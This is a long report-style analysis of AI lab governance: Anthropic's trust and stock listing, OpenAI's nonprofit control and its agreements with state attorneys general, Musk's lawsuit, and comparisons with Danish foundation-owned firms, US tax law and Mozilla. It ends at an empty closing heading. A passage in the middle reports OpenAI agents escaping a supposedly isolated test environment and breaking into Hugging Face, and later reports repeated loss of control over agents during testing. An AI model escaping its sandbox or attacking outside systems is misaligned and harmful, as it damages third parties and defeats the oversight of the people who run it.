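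Founder control may even have made the trust easier for investors to accept. An investor who worried about trustees with no financial stake might reasonably have thought the founders were really in charge, since they have a strong interest in the share price and can overrule the trustees with the employees' help.

Many buyers may have paid little attention to either arrangement. Anthropic was the first large, almost entirely AI-focused company to list, and Stan reports that Sam Altman said demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. Investors competing for scarce shares are in a poor position to bargain over votes. One of the harshest public criticisms was about the price. The research firm New Constructs said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of its value at the offer price.

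Investors may also have doubted that the trust would cost them much. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also reads it as ruling out a slowdown in AI development unless the rest of the industry joins in. An investor who believed this would put the yearly chance of a costly intervention near zero, and the discount would almost vanish. A high share price would then suggest that buyers did not expect the trust to put the mission ahead of profit when the two conflicted. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly".

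The listing is therefore fairly good evidence that markets accept founder control. It is only weak evidence that they accept a control body, because no known decision by Anthropic's trustees had yet cost shareholders a significant amount of money. Better evidence would be the change in the share price on the day the trust's directors blocked or delayed a profitable product.

### Pressure after a company goes public

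Investors may tolerate a structure when they buy shares and turn against it later. Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, listed in 2015 as a certified B Corp. To keep the certificate, it had to become a benefit corporation by the end of 2017. Dorff and colleagues describe how Etsy, under pressure from activist shareholders and with its business struggling, gave up the certificate instead. Etsy called conversion a "complicated, and untested process for existing public companies". The software company Veeva later showed that a public company could convert when it became a PBC in 2021, eight years after listing.

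Fisch and Solomon, two corporate law professors, ask whether a listed company can preserve the benefits of the PBC form now that Delaware has made it easier for shareholders to abandon the form. They also argue that PBCs are unlikely to behave differently from ordinary companies, because shareholders have the same basic powers over both. At Anthropic, the founders' votes largely remove the danger from other shareholders, and a campaign like the one at Etsy would probably fail. But those votes also leave the public with little power to object if the founders lose interest in the mission.

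Shareholders without votes can still sell, which can push down the share price and make growth more expensive to fund. At $83 a share, Anthropic would have to issue about 964 million shares to raise another $80 billion. If the price fell by 20%, it would have to issue about 1.2 billion. A lower price would also reduce the value of employees' stock pay, just when the trustees might need their support.

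Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's structure. Investors can apply such pressure without voting power, as OpenAI's did in November 2023. They had no right to choose its board, but Altman returned after a staff revolt and "huge pressure from investors" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

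### OpenAI's planned listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. CBS News reported that OpenAI had not decided when to list and said it might wait, because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". By the time Anthropic listed, OpenAI planned to go public in 2027.

OpenAI's listing could be a better test than Anthropic's of how investors value a control body. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director, and no founder is known to hold special voting shares that could override it. Investors would have to judge nonprofit control by itself, and they could use Anthropic's share price for comparison. The test would be less clear if OpenAI gave its leaders special voting shares before the listing, as Anthropic did.

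## How charity law, attorneys general and courts hold a structure in place

OpenAI's investors accepted nonprofit control, but in December 2024 OpenAI's leaders had proposed to end it. They changed the plan while the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the two states' chief legal officers, were examining it. The attorneys general had a say because OpenAI began as a charity. No public official is known to have comparable power over Anthropic's trust or over an ordinary PBC.

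### Why leaving is harder than entering

Founders can create a charity by filing a few documents and accepting donations. From then on, the charity's money, inventions and shares have no private owner and must serve the purpose in its founding documents. The charity may sell what it owns, but it has to get a fair price and spend the proceeds on the same purpose. For example, it can't sell a laboratory worth $100 million for $20 million to a company that its managers are about to join.

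OpenAI's nonprofit held control of the business as well as a claim on its profits, which made its stake harder to price than a laboratory. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Elon Musk, said what happened was like a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The comparison fits the December 2024 plan better than the final arrangement, in which the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors.

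Members of the public generally can't sue a charity that strays from its purpose, but the state attorney general can sue on their behalf. In OpenAI's case, the people represented are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware had authority because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. California had authority under a state law cited in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). That law makes the state's attorney general the main supervisor of charitable assets, including those of out-of-state charities that do business in California.

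### From the first plan to the agreement

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI wanted to convert. Two months later, OpenAI set out its plan for the nonprofit to give up control in exchange for equity.

Opposition grew in April 2025, when the *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), published by the San Francisco Foundation and addressed to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of "numerous violations of law". The first violation it listed was a failure to protect nonprofit assets for a charitable purpose. The same month, an open letter titled *Not For Private Gain*, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to stop the conversion. Its main argument was that money could not replace control. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to make sure that artificial general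 intelligence benefits humanity, and a charity with a large endowment but no power over the leading developer would be worse placed to do that.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Jennings's office says that this followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) also mentioned its discussions with both offices, its own deliberation and the advice of civic leaders. The company blamed much of the opposition on Musk and other "detractors" who stood to profit if OpenAI failed.

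Both accounts are self-serving, since Jennings had reason to take credit and OpenAI had reason to flatter an official whose decision it was waiting for. But investors had asked for a simpler structure and OpenAI's leaders had wanted to end nonprofit control, so neither group's wishes explain why that control survived. Legal pressure is the most plausible reason, but it included Musk's lawsuit and the public campaign as well as the two reviews, and nobody can separate their effects.

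Another five months of negotiation followed. Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to examine the terms. She wanted the safety mission to come before the company's financial interests, and she wanted the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day.

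Neither document is an approval. Bonta agreed not to object, provided that what OpenAI had told his office was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his other rights. Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and disputes go to a state court in San Francisco. Because the agreement is a contract between OpenAI and the attorney general, it depends on the attorney general's willingness to enforce it.

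The attorneys general protected the nonprofit's control of OpenAI much better than its original financial claim. They let OpenAI remove the cap on investors' returns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition's open letter, calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though it describes the safety concessions as valuable.

California also required OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state, which is unrelated to the mission. This is the agreement's first condition, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists it among the concessions Bonta won. An attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries but is also an elected official with an interest in local jobs, so a company that can threaten to leave has some bargaining power even when charity law is against it.

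### What OpenAI agreed to

*Not For Private Gain* counts 20 concessions. The table gives the most important ones and what the public knew about each roughly a year later.

| Condition | Record in the first year |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Kept |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | The rule is in the charter; critics doubt that the company follows it |
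| The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, including a halt to a release | The committee formally asked for two delays |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board | Kept |
| Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Kept, with Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 |
| The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | None by September 2026, when the first was not yet due |
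| Most of the company's directors are independent, as judged by the company's board | Disputed |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | Terms not public; critics found no staff for oversight |
| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes | No such change known |
| Leaders of the Foundation and the company meet the attorney general's office regularly | Nothing public |
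| Directors who sit on both boards take yearly training in their separate duties | Nothing public |

The condition on safety and security goes beyond the balancing that PBC law requires, because it bars OpenAI's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests at all on these matters. How much this restricts them depends on which decisions count as matters of safety and security, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. A decision about how long to test a model clearly seems to qualify. A decision to spend less on monitoring to make a product cheaper might qualify or might count as ordinary business.

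Under the 21-day rule, the Foundation must send the attorney general a notice with all the material facts before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for its special Class N shares, or a move out of California. If any of them are missing, the notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can then hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

The rule gives the attorney general time but no veto, so to stop a change he would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. The agreement also leaves the decision to give up Class N shares, "if ever", to the Foundation's own board. OpenAI's leaders could therefore try again to end nonprofit control, but they could not do it as quietly as xAI dropped its benefit corporation status.

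The wording on directors contains a smaller gap. The Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint them, but the agreement does not use that word for the power to remove them. In an update soon after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain described the right to fire directors as "non-exclusive". If shareholders can also remove directors, they could dismiss one they consider too cautious, though the Foundation would choose the replacement.

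### The first year under the agreement

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed all 20 concessions. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three potentially breached, one partly kept and one uncertain. The last two, the annual report and the second independent director, were not yet due. Even these critics did not call any concession clearly broken, but they could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the 20. Much of the evidence needed to settle the rest is private, including the contract that gives the safety committee its power of approval.

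The strongest evidence of compliance came from Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, who testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay "two times" and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. His testimony did not establish how long the delays were or which models they affected, so it shows that the committee uses its power but not how much the delays burden the company.

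An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about the committee's reach. OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

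Not For Private Gain treats this as a possible breach of the duty to consider only the mission on safety matters. Directors who cared only about the mission could also have misjudged the danger or never heard about it, so a serious mistake does not prove that anyone put profit first. It is unclear whether the safety committee knew of the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

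The committee's capacity is a separate problem. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain could find no Foundation employee whose job was to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his full view of the Foundation's role. But it is an odd description of a body that matters legally mainly because it controls the company.

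On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board, about six weeks before its deadline for having a second director who does not sit on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit in the same field and advised the US government on testing advanced models. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general. In his government role, he recuses himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

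The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that graded the company a year after the agreement, says Christiano's appointment met the requirement. It calls the appointment "the bare minimum" and suggests that OpenAI timed it to quiet the anger over the Hugging Face attack. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. If the board decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four of those nine to remove the company's directors. The two have more influence on the safety committee, where technical knowledge matters and which has the formal power to delay a model.

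The website also accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission statement during the restructuring, but Not For Private Gain says the promise to keep the mission has been fulfilled. The two may refer to different texts. The agreement protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and an organisation can describe its mission differently elsewhere without changing that certificate.

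Critics have a better case on conflicts of interest. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the agreement OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreement requires an independent majority, but it lets the company's board judge whether a director's other interests matter. OpenAI may therefore meet the requirement even if most outsiders would not consider the board independent.

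As for the annual report, the first fell due around the end of October 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ran dangerous tests without enough supervision. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent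 effort" to understand what happened and had strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also have used against an ordinary company for the same conduct. The lawsuit shows that he is ready to act against OpenAI, but not that nonprofit control made it easier for him to sue.

It also casts doubt on how much the regular meetings achieve. OpenAI had agreed to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations, but he complains that it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He did learn from OpenAI that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has yet ruled on either account.

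### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Private lawsuits are the other way to enforce a charity's purpose, and Musk brought the most important one. He helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without telling him. The jury gave a verdict on two claims. The first, breach of charitable trust, was that OpenAI's leaders had misused money given for a charitable purpose. The second, unjust enrichment, was that they had kept gains that were not fairly theirs.

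The trial took place in federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026. After deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the verdict on 18 May and dismissed both claims as untimely.

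Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers hinted an appeal would be difficult. Whether the deadline had passed was a question of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Appeals courts are less willing to overturn a jury's findings of fact than a judge's reading of the law.

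The verdict left the main legal questions open. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's donations came with binding conditions, which OpenAI's lawyers denied, or whether Altman and Brockman had broken them. No court has found that the two men stole a charity, though Musk says the only open question is when they did so.

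The result also shows a weakness in relying on donors to sue. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages over several years. A donor who sues after the first stage may be unable to show much harm, and one who waits for the last may miss the deadline. Attorneys general are better placed because they can step in before a change takes effect, as they did in 2024.

Musk's case still helped people who wanted closer supervision, because Kolter's account of the two delays and Taylor's description of the Foundation both came from the trial. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit his agreement because of the evidence emerging in court, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Nothing suggests that he has reopened it.

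### A PBC with no charity above it

The law gives much less protection to a PBC that has never belonged to a charity. Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Customers, employees and members of the public cannot sue on this ground, even if the company promised to benefit them.

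At a private company worth $852 billion, as OpenAI was in June 2026, a 2% stake costs about $17 billion, so only a few of the largest investors could bring a case. A stock market listing makes the threshold much lower, because shareholders can then qualify with $2 million of stock instead. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, 2% of the company would be worth about $28 billion, but $2 million is only about 24,100 shares. Two thousand supporters of the company's mission with $1,000 of stock each could meet the threshold together.

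Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue. Because the statute protects almost any informed and disinterested balancing decision, a court has little to review. Under the code, a failure to balance is also not bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter makes it so, so directors will seldom have to pay damages. The shareholders with the most money at stake are more likely to complain that a board gave up too much profit than too little.

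Leaving PBC status is even simpler. The board proposes a change to the charter, holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, and the company files the amendment. No attorney general reviews the price, because shareholders already own the business. The company doesn't have to set aside money for the public benefit it has abandoned. Founders can add stricter rules to the charter at the start, but Jens Dammann's study of listed PBCs found that most do not.

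Anthropic's trust provides some of the protection that charity law gives OpenAI. Because an amendment has to start with the board, directors elected by the trust could refuse to propose one that ended PBC status. Their ability to block it depends partly on the trust's power to replace directors who would support the amendment, which is limited. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. It nominates a fourth, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which she expects the founders to control. Stavros Gadinis told her that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

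An attorney general could take the OpenAI Foundation to court on the public's behalf if it neglected its mission. Anthropic has no such outside enforcer, and if its trustees stopped doing their job, the people best placed to object would be the founders, employees and investors whom the trustees are supposed to watch.

### Whether enforcement encourages or deters founders

Strict enforcement could make nonprofit control more attractive, because donors and recruits have reason to value a promise that founders can't take back. OpenAI's leaders had strong financial reasons to end nonprofit control in 2024 but failed to do so. A new lab under nonprofit control could cite this outcome to convince sceptics of its intentions. Founders of plain PBCs have no comparable example to cite.

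But founders also have to consider that they may change their minds. A startup can begin as an ordinary company, become a PBC later and then add a trust, as its needs and its investors' views become clearer. A charity that finds it needs billions of dollars must negotiate with public officials who can insist on permanent conditions. OpenAI's reviews lasted more than a year, and the agreement still requires its leaders to meet Bonta's office every few months. The control body also takes on legal risk, since Bonta named the Foundation as a defendant for what the company's models did. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a founder who expects to need investors not to start with a charity. American tax rules on foundations that own businesses are another reason for that advice.

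No other prominent lab is known to have put an investor-funded business under a charity, but the dates don't support deterrence by regulators as the reason. Anthropic, Inflection and xAI all chose other forms between 2021 and 2023, before Jennings opened her review. Daniela Amodei's stated reasons for rejecting a nonprofit were about selling shares, not about regulators. Musk went to court to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, but he had set up xAI as a company that could drop its own public purpose within thirteen months.

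Thinking Machines Lab appeared in February 2025, during the dispute, which could have deterred its founders from choosing a charity, but they had the same need for capital as the others. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit that same year, but it has no investors to satisfy. A survey of founders and their lawyers on whether they considered a charity, and why they rejected it, could test the deterrence argument directly, but none seems to exist.

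## Why foundation-owned companies are common in some countries and rare in others

Foundations control some of northern Europe's largest brewers, drug makers and engineering firms, and a few have done so for more than a century. In the United States, a 1969 tax law stopped most charitable foundations from owning businesses. These older cases help show whether nonprofit control is rare in AI because it harms companies or because law and finance make it difficult.

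### Who holds the votes at Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Zeiss

An "industrial foundation" is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in an ordinary business. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) explains that founders usually create one late in life, instead of leaving the company to heirs or selling it to investors. In Denmark, a founder who gives a controlling stake to a foundation can't take it back. The foundation's board generally chooses its own successors, as the OpenAI Foundation's board does.

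The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since 1882. According to *Do companies need owners?* (Thomsen and Rose, 2002), it holds more than half the votes. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the foundation's whole board, so neither the brewery's managers nor its investors choose the people who control the company.

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has two classes of shares. Its foundation owns all the A shares through a holding company. These make up about 24% of the share capital, and each carries ten times as many votes as a publicly traded B share. The foundation also owns B shares worth about 4% of the capital, so it holds about 77% of the votes with only 28% of the capital. Novo Nordisk could issue new B shares equal to about 1.7 times its existing capital before the foundation's share of the votes fell to half, whereas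 the OpenAI Foundation would keep control of OpenAI however many new shares the company issued.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has also used its power. In late 2025 the company's chair and six other directors left after disagreeing with the foundation about how much of the board to replace, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company. OpenAI's nonprofit directors tried to remove the chief executive in 2023 and failed, but he was popular, whereas the Danish foundation was replacing outside directors during a slump in the company's share price.

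At Bosch, the German engineering company, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has no votes. A separate trust company holds about 93% of the votes but has almost no claim on the profits. Anthropic's trust similarly separates control from profits, but most of Anthropic's profits belong to private investors, while most of Bosch's belong to a charity.

The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which the physicist Ernst Abbe set up in 1889, owns all the shares of the optics company Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott, and its statutes forbid it to sell them. Zeiss has still raised money on the stock market by listing a subsidiary that makes medical equipment and keeping a majority of its shares. An AI developer would find this harder to copy, because the models that need the most capital are the ones its mission is meant to govern.

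### How common the arrangement is in Denmark

Industrial foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and 70% of the value of its stock market, according to Hansmann and Thomsen. Thomsen's *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy* (2013) estimates that foundation-owned companies make up only 5% to 10% of the economy, depending on the measure, but account for most of the country's stock market value and research spending.

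The figures differ so much because a few of these companies are enormous. The 70% figure measures control rather than ownership, since other investors own much of the stock. AI is similar in that few companies have a control body, but two of the most valuable do. But Denmark's foundations are spread across many industries, while the two AI companies share a history.

Danish law helps explain why foundation-owned companies are so common in Denmark. It recognises industrial foundations as a distinct type of organisation, lets them exist mainly to run a business and doesn't require them to give anything to charity. In return, they must publish annual reports and accept government supervision. Foundations also own companies in Germany, Sweden, Switzerland and several other European countries, and charitable trusts control the Tata group in India. But Thomsen found no country where foundation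 ownership matters as much as it does in Denmark.

Founders and managers sometimes adopt foundation ownership for their own benefit. Hansmann and Thomsen note that companies elsewhere, most notably in the Netherlands, have often used foundations to protect managers from shareholders, extend a family's control or avoid tax.

### Profits, borrowing and survival

Under standard theory, foundation-owned companies should do badly. The foundation's directors receive fixed fees, rarely if ever own shares in the company, and don't answer to anyone who wants a dividend. A hostile buyer can't remove them. But in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than others among Denmark's 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992. Thomsen and Rose found that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen were at least as efficient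 as other listed companies after adjusting for risk.

The results are less favourable in Germany, where foundation-owned companies have performed slightly worse financially than similar firms. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2020) concludes from the wider evidence that foundation-owned companies perform comparably to other private companies. This is enough to reject the claim that nonprofit control ruins a business, but it doesn't show that nonprofit control improves performance.

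The most detailed evidence on long-term behaviour comes from Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*. They followed 394 Danish foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with roughly 50,000 other firms, then separately with large firms and with family firms. They excluded financial companies and very small businesses. The differences below are adjusted for size, profitability, industry and year.

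| Measure for foundation-owned firms | Compared with all other firms | Compared with large firms | Compared with family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 percentage points lower | 2.7 points lower | 2.6 points lower |
| Closures and takeovers | Less likely | Less likely | No clear difference |
| Managers leaving each year | 0.07 fewer per firm | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer, weak evidence |
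| Share of assets funded by owners' capital | 11 percentage points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.007 higher | 0.010 higher |

The largest practical difference is that foundation-owned firms borrow less. Before adjustment, owners' capital funded 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other firms. Low debt makes a company less likely to fail in a bad year, and many foundations have a duty to keep their company alive.

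The evidence for longer investment horizons is much weaker. The index combines nine measures of investment, employment and finance, and the gap between foundation-owned firms and others is tiny and comes mostly from the finance measures. Foundation-owned firms did better on the investment measures than firms in general, but not better than family firms, and data on research spending were poor for unlisted companies. These results give little support to the hope that foundation ownership would make an AI lab more patient about safety.

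Foundation boards still respond to losses. Managers at foundation-owned companies left less often than those at other firms in normal years, but a loss raised their departure rate by more, enough to erase the difference.

### Whether founders gave away companies that were already sound

Thomsen and colleagues estimated that 30% of foundation-owned firms survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other firms. Of their results, this is the most vulnerable to selection bias, because founders usually donate companies that have already succeeded.

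An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a third of all companies reach age 20 and 30% of those reach 40, whoever owns them. Then 10% of all companies reach 40. If founders hand companies to foundations only after 20 years, 30% of foundation-owned companies will reach 40 even if the foundations do nothing to help. These invented figures reproduce the whole gap. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' history explains part of the gap.

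Adjusting for size and profit doesn't remove the problem, since a founder may know things about a company's prospects that don't appear in its accounts. The comparison with family firms is fairer, because families also tend to keep successful businesses. In that comparison, the difference in closures and takeovers was no longer statistically clear, but foundation-owned companies still borrowed less, so the finding on borrowing is more reliable than the one on survival.

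IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that foundation-owned companies in 28 countries scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than others on environmental, social and governance ratings. Selection also affects this finding, because a founder who gives a company to a foundation may already have built a responsible one.

### Why some foundation boards do better than others

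Hansmann and Thomsen partly avoid the selection problem by comparing foundations with one another. They scored the foundations that own 110 Danish companies on how clearly, objectively and intensely their governance focused directors on the company's performance. Companies whose foundations scored higher performed better. Founders set many of the governance rules long ago, so recent profits are less likely to have determined them.

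One possible reason is that managers have a harder time winning over directors who keep some distance from them. In related work, Hansmann and Thomsen call such directors "virtual owners" because they see decisions much as an outside owner would. The other possible reason is that directors come to identify with the job the founder gave them. Hansmann and Thomsen think only the second reason can explain how well foundation-owned companies do overall, but their data can't separate the two.

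OpenAI compares poorly on the separation between foundation and company, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) contrast this with the Novo Nordisk Foundation's independent board, though the Danish foundation has also shared a chair with its company since late 2025. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from their company than the OpenAI Foundation's directors are from theirs.

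But the Danish research measures success mainly by profit. A typical charter, such as the one for the foundation that owns the paint maker Hempel, puts the company's health first and lets the foundation give away what is left over. A body that controls an AI company has to be willing to hurt the company when the mission requires it. The Danish research shows that people with no financial stake can oversee a business competently, but it provides little evidence about whether they would restrain a profitable one.

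### How American law limits foundation ownership

Industrial foundations were common in the United States before 1969, according to Hansmann and Thomsen. Congress worried that wealthy families were using tax-exempt foundations to keep control of their companies while giving little to charity. It responded with what is now section 4943 of the tax code, *Taxes on excess business holdings*.

The limit applies to private foundations, which are charities that usually get their money from one person, family or company. It doesn't generally apply to public charities, which draw support from a wider range of donors. According to the IRS, a private foundation may hold up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus the share held by "disqualified persons", who include the foundation's major donors, their close relatives and its managers. The limit can rise to 35% if an unrelated person has effective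 control of the company.

Suppose a founder leaves 60% of a $1 billion company to a private foundation and 15% to her children. The children's votes reduce the stake the foundation may keep from 20% to 5%, so it holds an excess of 55%, worth $550 million. A foundation that receives shares as a gift generally has five years to sell the excess. After that, according to the textbook author William Raabe, it owes a yearly tax of 10% of the excess, here $55 million. If it still doesn't sell, a second tax of 200% applies, which would be $1.1 billion, more than the whole company is worth.

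The rules on nonvoting stock are looser. According to the statute as published by Missouri Southern State University, a foundation may hold such stock if disqualified persons together hold no more than 20% of the votes. An American founder could therefore come close to the Bosch arrangement if whoever held the votes was not a disqualified person.

In 2018 Congress added an exception for Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. Morgan Lewis' *Private Foundations May Now Own Philanthropic Businesses* notes that the company has given all its profits to charity since 1982. To qualify, a foundation must own all the voting stock without having bought it, and must receive all the company's net operating income. The donor's family can't run the business, and most of the foundation's directors must be independent of the family and the company's management.

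Fox and Headley think other foundations might be unable to meet these conditions (*Newman's Own Exception to Excess Business Holdings Rule*). The law firm Adler & Colvin expects most family foundations to fail the independence tests unless they change their governance (*Excess Business Holdings*, 2018). The rule on profits is an even bigger obstacle for an AI developer, because a company that must hand over all its profits has none to spend on computing.

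Where the 1969 law doesn't apply, nonprofit control has continued to spread in the United States. Hansmann and Thomsen point to hospitals, where a nonprofit parent often controls a separately incorporated hospital and sometimes a health insurer. Few ordinary businesses are still controlled by nonprofits. One is the Hershey chocolate company, where a school trust has held most of the votes for nearly a century.

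When California's nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the state required them to preserve their charitable assets in independent foundations, such as the California Endowment. These foundations did not control the insurers. OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement in 2024.

### Why the limit does not apply to OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, despite its name. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 claims this status because 86.75% of the nonprofit's support over five years came from the public, compared with the usual minimum of one third. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a UCLA law school paper, Ellen Aprill explains that it still qualified after the October 2025 recapitalization. The New York Times also described the Foundation as "not private" in a December 2026 report on its first tax filing since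 the recapitalization, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

Tax rules generally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, and the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors. If it were classified as a private foundation, it would be far above the 20% limit and would probably have to give up control or pay ruinous taxes. It could not use the Newman's Own exception, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board and investors have a claim on the profits.

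As a public charity, the Foundation is also exempt from the rule that private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and 5% of that is more than $8 billion. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, though it had held the new shares for only two months.

The status could become harder to keep if OpenAI ever pays dividends. The test is based on income, not the value of assets, and from 2020 to 2024 the nonprofit's public support was $7.7 million out of a total of $8.9 million. Dividends count in that total, but gains from selling shares don't. On those figures, about $14 million in dividends, less than 0.01% of the value of the stake, would have pushed public support below one third of the total. A charity can sometimes qualify with as little as 10%, and new donations would help, so this is a constraint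 to plan around rather than an immediate threat.

A new lab could not count on the same treatment. If its founder gave most of the shares to a new foundation and nobody else donated much, the foundation would probably be private and subject to the limit. This question doesn't arise for Anthropic's purpose trust, so other founders can copy it without attracting public donations.

### Mozilla

The nearest precedent in technology is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. The Mozilla Foundation, a public charity, began in 2003 and set up the Mozilla Corporation two years later to run the business. The foundation owns all of the corporation, so there are no outside investors to object when the mission reduces profit.

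Mozilla could do without investors because a browser is cheap to develop compared with a leading AI model, and because Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Those payments have supplied most of Mozilla's revenue for many years. Google also makes Chrome, which took much of Firefox's audience. Firefox's share of desktop browsing has fallen from about 30% around 2010 to single digits, while the foundation has kept full legal control.

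Mozilla shows that a nonprofit can keep control of a technology company for two decades, but that owning all of it doesn't make the company independent of the businesses that provide its revenue. Anthropic similarly depends on Amazon and Google for computing power.

### What AI developers can learn from these companies

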